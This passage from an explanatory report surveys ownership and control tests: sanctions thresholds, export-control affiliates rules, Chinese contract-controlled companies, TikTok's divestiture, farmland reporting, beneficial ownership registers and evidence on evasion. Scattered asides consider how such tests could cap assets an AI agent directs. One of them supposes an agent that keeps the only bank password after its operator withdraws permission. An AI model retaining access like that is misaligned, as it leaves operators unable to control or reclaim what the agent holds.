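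When a sanctioned person owns part of a company through another company, OFAC counts the intermediate company's stake in full if the person owns at least 50 percent of that company, and otherwise not at all. Suppose a sanctioned man owns 50 percent of company A and 10 percent of company B, and A owns 40 percent of B. OFAC adds A's 40 percent to his 10 percent, so the total is 50 percent and the sanctions apply to B. If he sold a single share of A to an outsider, OFAC would count only his own 10 percent of B.

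Owners have restructured their holdings to get below the 50 percent threshold. In April 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg and his company Renova, which owned 63.42 percent of the Swiss pump maker Sulzer. Within days, Sulzer bought back 5 million of its shares from Renova, which cut Renova's stake to 48.83 percent but left it by far the largest shareholder. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) confirmed that Sulzer was free of sanctions.

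The Treasury demanded more from En+, a Russian energy and metals company, which it had sanctioned by name that same month. Oleg Deripaska cut his stake from about 70 percent to 44.95 percent. He also had to accept a 35 percent limit on his votes and a mostly independent board. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on En+ in January 2019. The New York Times reported that month, citing a confidential document, that Deripaska and his allies would together still own a majority. In both cases the final stake was a little under half, but only En+ had to satisfy officials about who would run the company.

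British sanctions law covers a company if a sanctioned person owns more than 50 percent of it or could be expected to have its affairs run as they wish. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal remarked that President Putin might then control every company in Russia, which would make all of them subject to sanctions. A few weeks later, the High Court read the test more narrowly and looked for actual influence over a company. The American rule avoids this difficulty but exempts Sulzer.

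### The Commerce Department's affiliates rule

The Commerce Department adopted a similar percentage for export controls in September 2025. It lists foreign companies that need a license to receive certain American goods. Before the change, a separate subsidiary of a listed company usually needed no license of its own. The new Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the department wanted to stop restricted companies from trading through "legally distinct" affiliates.

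The BIS rule counts different owners' stakes together, as the Treasury's rule does. In an example from the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), the rule covers a company if two listed companies own 30 and 20 percent of it. If they own 30 and 19 percent, the rule does not apply automatically, even if they appoint the whole board. When the owners are subject to different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to the company, even if only the smaller shareholder is subject to them.

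If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but cannot find out how much, it must investigate further or apply for a license. This puts the burden of a hidden shareholding on the exporter, which can refuse to ship until the customer produces its records.

The rule had been in force for less than six weeks when the department suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. On November 9, 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, the department extended it through January 10, 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The department has neither repealed nor changed the rule, so the restrictions will return after that date unless it acts again. This history doesn't show how well the percentage works, because the governments were bargaining over trade.

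### Chinese companies controlled by contract

China restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses. Foreigners have generally been limited to 50 percent of companies that provide commercial internet services, and they may not own online news or video companies at all. Yet foreigners can buy shares in Alibaba or Baidu in New York. These are shares in Cayman Islands companies that control the restricted Chinese businesses through contracts. American accounting rules treat those businesses as variable interest entities, the category Nexstar also used for Mission's stations.

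The internet company Sina used this structure when it listed in New York in 2000. Usually the founder or another Chinese citizen holds title to the operating company and its licenses. The Cayman company owns a separate Chinese subsidiary, which signs several contracts with the founder and the operating company:

- a loan that pays for the founder's shares;
- a pledge of those shares as security;
- an option to buy the shares at the lowest price the law allows;
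- a power of attorney to vote them;
- a service agreement under which the operating company pays its profits as fees.

If the operating company takes in 100 million yuan and spends 70 million, the service fee can be set at 30 million. The founder then owns a company that makes no profit, and the foreign shareholders get the earnings. BCCI also used loans and advance rights over shares to control First American through its nominees, but it hid these arrangements from regulators, whereas Chinese companies describe their contracts in the documents they give to American investors.

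About half or more of the Chinese companies listed in the United States have used the structure in recent years, though the figure depends on the date and on which companies count as Chinese. The share is much higher by market value, since Alibaba, PDD, JD.com, Baidu and NetEase all use it.

Beijing probably tolerated the contracts because they brought in foreign money without giving foreigners the licenses. Young internet companies had few other ways to raise large sums, because Chinese banks required collateral and the domestic stock exchanges required a record of profits. Officials could still give orders to a Chinese founder and a Chinese license holder. The contracts' uncertain legal status also gave the government power over the companies that it could use without passing a new law.

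The Chinese government has declined to settle whether foreign investors may use contracts to control companies they are barred from owning. Under a draft foreign investment law in 2015, whether a company counted as foreign would have depended on who actually controlled it, including by contract, but the law passed in 2019 left this test out. In July 2021 the government barred foreign investment in companies that tutor children in school subjects, explicitly including investment through these contracts. Shares in TAL Education, one of the largest tutoring companies, fell by about 70 percent in a day. Since 2023 companies with such contracts have had to register with the securities regulator before listing abroad. The government thus accepts the structure in practice but does not guarantee that a court will enforce it.

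Court decisions have been mixed. In 2012 China's Supreme People's Court voided contracts through which a Hong Kong company had invested in a Chinese bank, because they used a lawful form to conceal an illegal purpose. Those contracts differed somewhat from the ones the internet companies use, but investors' lawyers took the ruling as a warning. In 2016 the same court refused to void the contracts behind Ambow, an education company.

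A founder can also cause trouble without going to court. In early 2011 Alibaba's managers ended the contracts that gave the group control of the payments company Alipay, which by then belonged to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said the central bank would not license a business under foreign control. Yahoo, which owned about 43 percent of Alibaba, complained that it had not known in advance. In a settlement that July, Ma's side promised Alibaba between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay was later sold or listed.

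In 2010 GigaMedia, a Taiwanese games company, dismissed the head of its Chinese business, who kept the business's official seals and registration papers. In China the seal authenticates a company's contracts and bank instructions, so GigaMedia could not run the business and stopped including it in its financial statements. An AI agent with the only working password to a bank account is in a similar position to the dismissed manager. The operator may have a valid contract and still need the bank's help to get the money back. A count of the agent's holdings based only on contracts would omit the account as soon as the operator withdrew its permission, even though the agent still had the password.

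### TikTok

A 2024 American law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American business or have the app banned. The law treats an app as controlled by a foreign adversary if people or companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly, or if it is subject to their direction or control, regardless of how much they own.

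In January 2026 TikTok transferred its American business to a joint venture in which ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, according to Fox Business' *TikTok avoids US ban by finalizing historic Trump-backed American majority ownership deal* (2026). Another 0.1 percent in Chinese ownership would reach the 20 percent limit. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX hold 15 percent each. Existing investors hold 30.1 percent, as Jacobs reported in *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban*. Others hold the remaining 5 percent.

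Americans hold at most 65.1 percent, because the other 80.1 percent that Fox Business describes as American includes MGX's 15 percent. The difference doesn't matter under the 2024 law, because MGX is from the United Arab Emirates, which is not one of the four countries the law covers. But ByteDance and MGX's combined 34.9 percent would be well over a limit on all foreign ownership, such as the FCC's 25 percent.

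According to the Hindustan Times' *TikTok-US deal*, the other owners include affiliates of General Atlantic and Susquehanna, investment firms that have also invested in ByteDance. If ByteDance and all of its existing investors in the venture acted together, they would hold exactly half of it. Owning shares in both companies is not evidence that they act together, and these firms are American, but they may have reasons to care about ByteDance's profits as well as the venture's.

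The venture leases TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and will retrain it on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. The 2024 law rules out any continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. President Trump formally decided in September 2025 that the plan met the law's requirements. That decision is hard to reconcile with the law's text, unless a lease followed by retraining does not count as cooperation.

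Virgin America's certificate depended on the airline being able to fly without the Virgin name. A similar condition would be harder for the American TikTok to meet, since users might notice a change of algorithm much sooner than passengers would notice a missing logo. ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake is easy to verify, but it is little help in judging whether the venture could operate without ByteDance.

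### Farmland and decision-making authority

The United States Department of Agriculture (USDA) has proposed a test that works without any shareholding. Under a 1978 law, foreigners who buy, sell or hold an interest in American farmland must report it within 90 days. They held about 47.24 million acres in 2024, or 3.6 percent of the country's agricultural land, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Foreign Ownership of U.S. Agricultural Land Still Growing*. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office told USDA to make its data more reliable and share it with CFIUS sooner.

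At present an American company counts as foreign under this law if one foreigner owns 10 percent of it, if several foreigners acting together own 10 percent, or if unconnected foreigners own 50 percent. The proposal, published on June 25, 2026, would replace these tests with a single limit of 10 percent for all foreign owners combined. A timber fund with thirty unconnected foreign investors who each own 1.5 percent would be 45 percent foreign-owned, which is below the present limit but far above the proposed one. Any stake held by someone from a "foreign adversary" would count, however small.

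The company would also count as foreign if a foreigner "exercises decision-making authority" over it or its land, for example by directing the sale, lease or use of the property. Arnold & Porter's *USDA Proposes Major Overhaul of AFIDA Rules* (2026) contrasts this test with SEC Rule 13d-3, which depends on power over shares. A foreign firm that manages an American family's farm and decides which fields to lease out could make the family's company reportable without owning any of it. In USDA's example, the board members of a foreign nonprofit that buys farmland would be beneficial owners because they govern the nonprofit, though none has a financial interest in the land.

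The proposal does not define "decision-making authority". Arnold & Porter point out that this leaves it unclear whether the term covers ordinary investor protections, such as a right to approve the budget or block a sale. It is also unclear whether a foreign director on a large board would have such authority, since one director cannot decide anything alone. CFIUS, by contrast, lists some vetoes that do not amount to control.

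USDA defined "foreign adversary" much more carefully. Commenters suggested borrowing a definition based on a government's or person's hostile conduct. USDA rejected it because staff could not apply it to a particular report, and chose one that names four countries and lets the secretary of state add others. The same objection applies to decision-making authority. An official can look up a buyer's nationality, but would have to read the management contract and perhaps ask the tenants to find out who decides what happens on a farm.

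USDA's proposed rules would raise the penalties for late reporting, but the Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act (AFIDA) would still only require disclosure. It does not let USDA block or undo a purchase (Mondaq, *USDA Proposes Major Overhaul Of AFIDA Rules*, 2026). CFIUS can generally review farmland deals only in certain cases, such as when the land is near a military base.

USDA has not issued a final rule. It reopened the comment period on November 27 and will accept comments until December 11, according to Wiley's *USDA Reopens AFIDA Comment Period* (2026). In October it published a draft of the new electronic reporting form. Arnold & Porter's November advisory, *USDA Proposes Major Overhaul Of AFIDA Rules* (2026), treats the form as a clue to which proposals USDA will keep, because electronic forms are costly to rebuild.

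Of these tests, the farmland proposal comes closest to measuring what a cap on an AI agent would need to count. It is based on who can direct an asset's use, so it would cover an agent that leases out a warehouse it does not own. However, a cap would need a clearer definition of decision-making authority, because USDA's wording does not settle whether an agent has that authority when it can propose a lease but a human must sign it.

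## Registers of who owns companies

USDA can apply its farmland rules only if it can find out who ultimately owns or controls a company that buys land. This is difficult for USDA, and for officials who enforce sanctions or bank laws, because the shareholder on record is often another company. Since 2016, many countries have set up central registers in which companies must name their beneficial owners, who must be human beings.

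### From shares to a senior manager

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering, defines beneficial owners as the people who ultimately own, control or benefit from a company. Its standard for banks describes a three-step search. A bank first looks for anyone with a controlling share, for which FATF gives 25 percent as an example. If nobody has one, or the bank doubts that those people are really in charge, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means, such as a contract. If it still finds nobody, it records a senior manager.

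Many countries adapted these steps for their registers. Knobel argues that in practice these countries turned "ownership or control" into "controlling ownership", so the search tends to stop once someone passes the threshold. He wants companies to name every shareholder, because 0.01 percent of a large listed company may be worth millions of dollars and a tax office may want to know who owns it. By 2020, Argentina, Botswana, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia required companies to register anyone who owned even one share.

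The last step ensures that there is always a name, but the named manager may only be following the investors' instructions. An investigator can still question the manager. The name would be much less useful for enforcing a cap on what an AI agent holds, because it doesn't show whose total should include the company's money.

### The American and British tests

Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, a beneficial owner is anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) wrote the detailed rule in 2022. Senior officers automatically had substantial control, as did anyone who could appoint or remove a senior officer or most of the board, or who had substantial influence over important decisions. Almost every company has a senior officer, so the rule produced a name without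 a separate last step.

The Act exempts 23 kinds of organization, such as banks and listed companies, mostly because they already report to another regulator, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Corporate Transparency* (2026). The exemptions also cover companies with more than 20 full-time employees, an American office and more than $5 million in yearly receipts, which FinCEN considers less likely to launder money.

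Britain opened its register of "people with significant control" in 2016, and anyone can search it for free. A company must name every person who holds more than 25 percent of its shares or votes, who can appoint or remove a majority of its board, or who has significant influence or control in some other way. If a trust meets one of these conditions, the company must also name the people who control the trust. A company with nobody to name reports this and does not have to name a manager instead.

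The table shows who would normally appear if the owners act independently and nobody else has control.

| Owners' shares | FATF steps, with a threshold of more than 25% | British register | American rule of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | Both owners | Both owners | Both owners and the senior officers |
| Four with 25% each | A senior manager | Nobody | All four owners and the senior officers |
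| Five with 20% each | A senior manager | Nobody | The senior officers |

The four owners with 25 percent each appear only under the American rule, because its threshold is "at least" 25 percent and the others' is "more than" 25 percent. The European Union will switch to "25 percent or more" in July 2027.

### Three ways to leave no name

Five owners with 20 percent each break no rule, and if they are independent, perhaps none of them controls the company. If they have agreed to vote together, British law treats each of them as holding the combined 100 percent, so the company must name all five. The American five percent rule for listed shares instead attributes the combined holding to the group. But the registrar sees only what the company files, and an unwritten agreement leaves little evidence.

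When a company's owner uses a nominee, the register may name the wrong person. British and American law both treat the person a nominee acts for as the real owner, so a nominee who knowingly registers himself as the real owner commits an offense. But his filing looks just like an honest one, as BCCI's nominees showed with their assurances to the Federal Reserve. Some people do not know that they are nominees. Open Ownership (2025), a nonprofit that advises governments on registers, describes a $3.4 million credit card fraud that used more than 70 companies, some in the names of victims. FATF asks countries to license nominees, ban them or make them disclose their role.

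It can be difficult to tell whether someone is a nominee. Knobel cites the Esteem case in Jersey, where trustees had never refused a request from Sheikh Fahad, who had put the assets into the trust. The court found that he did not control the trust, because the trustees might have judged each request to be reasonable. The FCC took the opposite view of similar evidence when it counted Mission's failure to replace any of Nexstar's programs as a sign of Nexstar's control. A person who approves every payment an AI agent proposes could also claim to have judged each one reasonable, and sometimes that would be true.

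Companies can also own each other. Suppose Alder owns 90 percent of Birch, and Birch owns 90 percent of Alder. Clara owns the other 10 percent of Alder, and David the other 10 percent of Birch. Clara's direct stake is well below 25 percent. But Alder's stake in Birch gives her an indirect interest in Birch's stake in Alder, and each trip around the circle adds 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the amount before. Her full economic share of Alder is therefore

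10 + 8.1 + 6.6 + 5.3 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 52.6 percent.

David has the other 47.4 percent. An official who stopped after following the circle twice would credit Clara with only 24.7 percent and leave her off the register.

Even the correct figure doesn't show who is in charge. The boards of Alder and Birch each cast 90 percent of the votes in the other company, so they can keep each other in office whatever Clara and David want. If the companies bought out Clara and David, no human would own any part of either, a possibility that also matters for companies run by AI agents. British law generally stops a subsidiary from owning shares in its parent, but not every country has such a rule. Knobel recommends that registers record the whole chain of ownership, because a list of the people at the end of it would not reveal circular ownership.

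### Asking for an untraceable company

People who want to hide their identity can often buy a company from a firm that sets up companies for customers. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how carefully such firms check identity in an experiment called *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as business consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in about 180 countries and asked to set up a company confidentially. They randomly varied the emails, so that some came from a country with little corruption, others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorism, and others mentioned the international rules or offered to pay extra.

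Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standard more often than firms in the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules made little difference, but firms asked for certified documents less often when the customer offered to pay extra to avoid them.

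Random variation makes these comparisons more convincing than a collection of scandals. But the researchers stopped before buying anything, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The emails also predate most central registers. The emails tested whether firms knew their own customers, and a register does not by itself improve that knowledge if the same firms file the information.

### What outsiders found in the British register

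For years Companies House, the British registrar, accepted most filings without checking whether they were true. In 2018 the government won its first conviction for giving false information in a company registration. The defendant, Kevin Brewer, had registered a company in the name of the politician Vince Cable to show how easy it was to file false details.

That year *The Companies We Keep*, by the campaign group Global Witness, analyzed the register's data on more than 4 million companies. It found over 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, and five people who between them controlled more than 6,000 companies. More than 10,000 companies had named a foreign company as their controller, which the rules usually do not allow. More than 300,000 said they had nobody to name.

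Many of the infants were probably adults who had typed the wrong year of birth, and a company with five equal owners is right to name nobody, so these counts do not give a rate of evasion. But the analysis showed that Companies House was accepting entries that a simple computer check would have rejected. It also showed the value of searching by person. Enforcing a cap on an AI agent would require that kind of search, to add up what one agent directs through many companies.

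In March 2024, Companies House gained the power to question and reject filings. Since November 18, 2025, new directors and people with significant control have had to prove their identity, usually by matching a photo of themselves to a passport or other document. People already in these roles had to do so over the following year. Authorized firms, including those that form companies, can carry out the check for their clients, so the quality of the checks depends partly on the kind of business that did poorly in *Global Shell Games*.

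The identity checks make it much harder to register an infant or use a politician's name. A willing nominee with a real passport can still pass, because the checks confirm his identity but not that he owns the company. The checks also change nothing for five owners who hold 20 percent each.

### The American register and its critics

American companies began reporting who owns them to FinCEN in January 2024, and most existing companies had until January 1, 2025. FinCEN expected about 32.6 million reports, but by early November 2024 only about a fifth of the companies had filed. Courts blocked the requirement on December 3, restored it on December 23, blocked it again three days later and revived it in February 2025, according to *BOI reporting* in Land Line, a magazine for truckers.

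Dieterle (2025), a legal policy fellow at the conservative Manhattan Institute, sets out the critics' case. In a survey published in December 2023, more than 80 percent of small business owners had not heard of the reporting requirement. A farmer might have separate companies for eggs, honey, crops and maple syrup and have to file a report for each. If all four reports were missing, fines of more than $600 a day for each could total more than $2,400 a day. However, the Act punishes only willful failures, so an owner who had never heard of it faced less risk than these figures suggest.

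Dieterle also calls the definition of control too vague. He imagines a small bar whose liquor supplier decides what it can stock. The choice of drinks is arguably an important decision about the business, so the supplier might count as a beneficial owner. This seems implausible if the bar can buy from someone else, but more plausible if a contract ties it to that supplier. The Department of Transportation similarly asked whether Virgin America could fly without the Virgin brand. But the department had months to examine one airline's contracts, while FinCEN expected millions of small businesses to judge such matters for themselves.

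In 2024 a federal court in Alabama held that Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce did not allow it to demand reports on their owners from companies that might do no business at all. An appeals court reversed that decision in December 2025.

Open Ownership replied that the government could reduce the burden without exempting anyone. An online form could ask owners with simple structures fewer questions and fill in details that other agencies already hold. According to Knobel, nearly 80 percent of companies in Britain have either a human shareholder or just one other company between them and a human owner, so a short form would suit most of them.

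Dieterle suggests that the tax authorities could build the database instead, because they already collect much of the information. But tax officials told GAO that only one of their forms, the application for an employer's tax number, is meant to collect information about beneficial owners, and applicants name a single "responsible party" on it. The government would therefore have to collect more information before the tax database could replace the register.

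The evidence that the register helped investigators is limited. In 2024 about 100 federal staff tried it for up to six months and made 1,700 searches. They evidently found it worth consulting while it was less than a fifth full, but the number of searches does not measure how many investigations it helped.

### The exemption of American companies

In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the Act against American companies and citizens. Later that month, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) limited the duty to report owners to foreign companies that register to do business in the United States. That left about 20,000 companies, or 0.06 percent of the original number, and they do not have to name their American owners.

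The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" against crime. The Treasury said that most small businesses were legitimate and that the reports were not worth the burden. In 2024 it had called the lack of timely ownership information the most significant gap in its defenses against money laundering. In its May 2026 report, GAO noted that the Treasury had published no analysis to support its new assessment.

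Most states collect the names of a corporation's directors or officers, but GAO found only three states and Washington, D.C., that ask for shareholders' names in regular reports. Delaware does not collect the names of the members or managers of limited liability companies, the most common kind of small American company. New York passed its own ownership reporting law for these companies, but the law uses the federal definition of a reporting company. When FinCEN narrowed that definition, New York's law came to cover only companies formed abroad.

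Banks still have to identify the owners of companies that open accounts. FinCEN pointed to this when it rejected GAO's recommendation to find ways of filling the gap. GAO answered that some transactions never go through such a bank and that banks do not collect the information when a company is set up. It cited a money launderer for the Sinaloa cartel who moved about $16.5 million in drug proceeds using shell companies in Wyoming. Companies like his no longer have to report their owners, though one case doesn't show how common the practice is.

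FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a final rule announced on August 11, 2026, and said it would delete the information that Americans had reported. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) points out that foreign owners can easily avoid being reported under the rule. A Panamanian company that registers to run a warehouse in Ohio must report its foreign owners, but if it forms an Ohio company to run the same warehouse, neither company has to report anyone.

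Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, asking a federal court in Oregon to strike down both rules. They argue that Congress did not authorize an exemption that removes more than 99.9 percent of the companies the Act covered, according to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. The Treasury's power to exempt a "class" of companies is broad, but it is hard to believe that Congress would have carefully listed 23 exemptions if it expected the Treasury to add one for nearly every other company.

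The states also want to stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to finish by February 2027. Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, have brought a separate case over roughly 15 million records. They argue that investigators cannot know in advance which companies they will need to examine, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. If a court restored the reporting duty after the records were deleted, companies would have to file again, and those with something to hide could reorganize first.

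### Who may look

The American database was mainly for law enforcement and other government agencies, and for banks with the company's consent. It was never open to the public. The European Union went further in 2018 and told member states to let anyone see the main details of a company's beneficial owners. Supporters expected journalists and campaigners to find links and false entries that officials had missed.

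The company Sovim and an individual challenged public access to Luxembourg's register. The individual said that publication would expose him and his family to risks such as kidnapping. On November 22, 2022, the European Court of Justice struck down the public's general right of access. The judges accepted that fighting money laundering could justify serious intrusions into private life. But they held that this one went beyond what was necessary, because an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances and then keep or pass on the information.

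The European Commission had argued against limiting access to people with a "legitimate interest" because the term was too hard to define. The court did not accept this as a reason to open the registers to everyone, but it said that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days, which temporarily shut out those groups too.

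A 2024 directive restored access for journalists, campaign groups and academics with a legitimate interest, and member states had until July 10, 2026, to put these provisions into law. Restricting access this way protects owners from curious neighbors while still letting reporters investigate. It may be less suited to finding errors, since Global Witness discovered the infant owners by downloading the entire British register, without having to name a suspect first.

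## How often these tests are evaded

Nobody knows how often people evade ownership and control tests, because successfully hidden holdings are never counted. The known cases ended in four ways, and only the first is evasion in the strict sense. BCCI broke the law by hiding what it owned. Viktor Vekselberg's company sold enough Sulzer shares to fall outside a rule, which lawyers call avoidance and which is usually legal. In other cases, the government waived or repealed the rule, or the holder kept the asset while the dispute went on.

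| Outcome | Case | Known count | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment that breaks the rule | BCCI and First American | 1 banking group | No known population |
| | Late or missing reports to the SEC, 2024 | 23 firms and individuals | No known population |
| | False filings at the British registrar | First conviction in 2018 | More than 4 million companies, but an unknown number of false filings |
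| Lawful arrangement just outside the rule | Companies that owned a single bank, 1970 | More than 1,000 | Their banks held about a third of commercial bank deposits |
| | Joint service agreements in television, 2014 | At least 94 markets | 210 markets |
| | Chinese companies controlled by contract | About half or more | Chinese companies listed in the United States |
| | Sulzer and En+ | 2 companies | No known population |
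| Waiver or repeal | Nexstar's purchase of Tegna | 1 waiver | No known population |
| | Exemption from the American company register | All but about 20,000 companies | About 32.6 million expected reports |
| Holding on while the case is fought | The hedge funds' votes in CSX | 2 funds | No known population |
| | Nexstar and WPIX | 1 station | No known population |

Most of the known counts are of things people did openly. The largest come from lawful arrangements and from the repeal of rules. In 2025, the Treasury removed far more companies from the American register than nominees could plausibly have hidden from it. Some cases could also be reclassified. For example, WPIX will count as a violation if the FCC issues a final order against Nexstar.

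Avoidance and concealment can look the same from outside. Vadim Moshkovich cut his stake in the Russian farming group Ros Agro to below 50 percent before sanctions hit, according to NDTV. Gennady Timchenko sold almost half of a Finnish fuel distributor days before he was sanctioned in 2014, according to Financial Advisor's *Russian Billionaires Reshape Their Fortunes While They Can*. Such a sale complies with the rule unless the buyer is a front and the seller still owns the shares.

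*Framing and detecting EU targeted sanctions evasion and circumvention techniques* (Nicolazzo and Anastasio, 2024) traces eight companies that changed hands between December 2021 and September 2022. In six of them, at least some of the shares went to a relative, business partner or other associate of the sanctioned owner. These transfers are suspicious, but they don't prove that the owners kept control. The researchers chose companies with fairly short ownership chains, so the eight cases don't show how often owners evade sanctions.

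### What the proven cases leave out

Investigators reached BCCI's loan files after a tip to a prosecutor, months before the bank collapsed. Rival airlines argued much of the case against Virgin America, and CSX sued the hedge funds. A hidden owner with no rivals and a business that stays solvent is much less likely to appear in the records.

Corporate fraud comes to light in similar ways. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended heavily on employees, journalists and industry regulators, not mainly on investors, auditors or the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

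The number of proven cases may be a poor measure of how often these tests are evaded, even when officials look for violations. In Thailand, for example, foreigners generally need permission to hold 50 percent or more of a company in certain industries, so some use Thai nominees. The Bangkok Post's *Just 4 of 26,000 firms found using Thai nominees* reports that inspectors examined 26,019 businesses in tourism, property, hotels and logistics and found four using nominees illegally, or about 0.015 percent.

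Yet a later investigation in eight provinces found 29 accounting firms and 140 accountants holding shares in 2,040 companies, as The Nation (2026) reported. That averages about twelve companies each. It is hard to believe that nearly all of the accountants are real investors, though some may be. Thai officials also reviewed cases where foreigners openly held 50 percent or more, and identified 6,551 foreign entities that may be operating without permission, according to The Nation's *Thailand intensifies crackdown on nominee business networks* (2026). Officials can find those entities in a database, but to prove that a shareholder is a nominee, they must show whose money he used.

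Counts of suspicious entries, by contrast, overstate evasion. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, found that 1.2 million of the 6.1 million entities in the data, or 20 percent, named no individual owner. Some had broken the law or made a mistake, but others lawfully had nobody to name. The same data listed one person as the owner of 1,296 companies. Campaigners had already linked that person to a firm that sells ready-made companies, so many of those entries may be innocent.

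### Holdings that gather just below a threshold

Researchers can look for avoidance without identifying who is doing it. If people arrange their holdings to stay under a threshold, there should be more holdings than expected just below it and fewer just above. Suppose investors must report stakes of 5 percent or more. Researchers can estimate how many stakes to expect near 5 percent by drawing a smooth curve through the stakes further from it.

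| Size of stake | Expected number | Actual number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% to under 4.5% | 220 | 220 | 0 |
| 4.5% to under 5.0% | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| 5.0% to under 5.5% | 180 | 130 | −50 |
| 5.5% to under 6.0% | 160 | 150 | −10 |
| 6.0% to under 6.5% | 140 | 140 | 0 |

There are 60 more stakes than expected (30 percent more) just below the reporting threshold, and 60 fewer than expected above it. So about 60 investors probably kept their stakes below the threshold to avoid reporting. These counts don't show whether any of them broke the law. They also don't reveal an investor who holds 12 percent through three nominees with 4 percent each, because none of those stakes is close to the threshold.

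The closest estimate of evasion comes from mergers. American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a merger above a certain value. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below that value. The contracts for these deals tended to leave room for assigning a lower price, for example by making part of the payment depend on later results or by paying the target's managers separately. Profit margins and prices later rose at the buyers and their competitors, which suggests that some of the deals reduced competition.

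Companies benefit from keeping mergers below the notification threshold because the authorities hardly ever investigate deals there. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* cites official figures showing that the authorities investigated about 8.4 percent of deals less than $50 million above the threshold. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that when the threshold rose sharply in 2001, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes almost all of that rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

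Companies can avoid filing by staying below both a value threshold and an ownership threshold. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in the American company Koppers, when the filing threshold was $15 million. At the same time it formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and no partner held 50 percent of it, according to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026). The Justice Department has won consent judgments against investors over a somewhat similar arrangement, under a rule against transactions designed to avoid filing.

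There seem to be no published estimates of this kind for ownership stakes at 5, 25 or 50 percent. Schedules 13D and 13G cover only holders above 5 percent, so they omit stakes just below that threshold. The British register likewise leaves out most people with 25 percent or less, and records larger stakes only in broad bands.

The ownership figures needed to apply a 50 percent test are often missing. OpenSanctions' *Down the ownership chain* (2026) describes a database that marks companies linked to sanctioned owners but applies no percentage, because reliable figures are rare in most of the countries where they matter. Nicolazzo and Anastasio found 1,871 European companies with a link above 50 percent to a sanctioned party and 819 with a link between 25 and 50 percent. The second range is too wide to show how many of those 819 companies have links just below 50 percent.

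Thailand has better figures, but they don't establish how often the tests are evaded either. TCIJ's *Thailand to Inspect 12 Provinces Over Suspected Nominee Companies* (2026) reports that about 97 percent of the country's 121,096 companies with both Thai and foreign owners are less than half foreign-owned. But the law gives honest investors a reason to stay below half too. Stakes of exactly 50 percent are also hard to interpret, because equal partnerships produce many of them. Jofre and Knobel think an even split is the most likely explanation for most of the roughly 384,000 British companies where two owners report matching stakes.

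### What a sudden rise in scrutiny reveals

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later devised a way to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies until it collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies. The economists compared them with clients of other auditors, counting only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

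Suppose fraud came to light at 6 percent of the former Andersen clients and 2 percent of the other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny exposes one fraud in three.

Their best estimate of the detection rate from the real data was also about one-third, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. They concluded that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If some fraud stayed hidden even at the former Andersen clients, the true detection rate is lower. Between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, former Andersen clients and other companies had similar rates of detected fraud, which supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were not unusually dishonest.

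This estimate covers corporate fraud rather than evasion of ownership tests, and much of that fraud was alleged in lawsuits that companies settled. The detection rate for hidden owners may well be lower, because a large listed company has auditors, employees and shareholders who can sue, while a shell company may have none of these.

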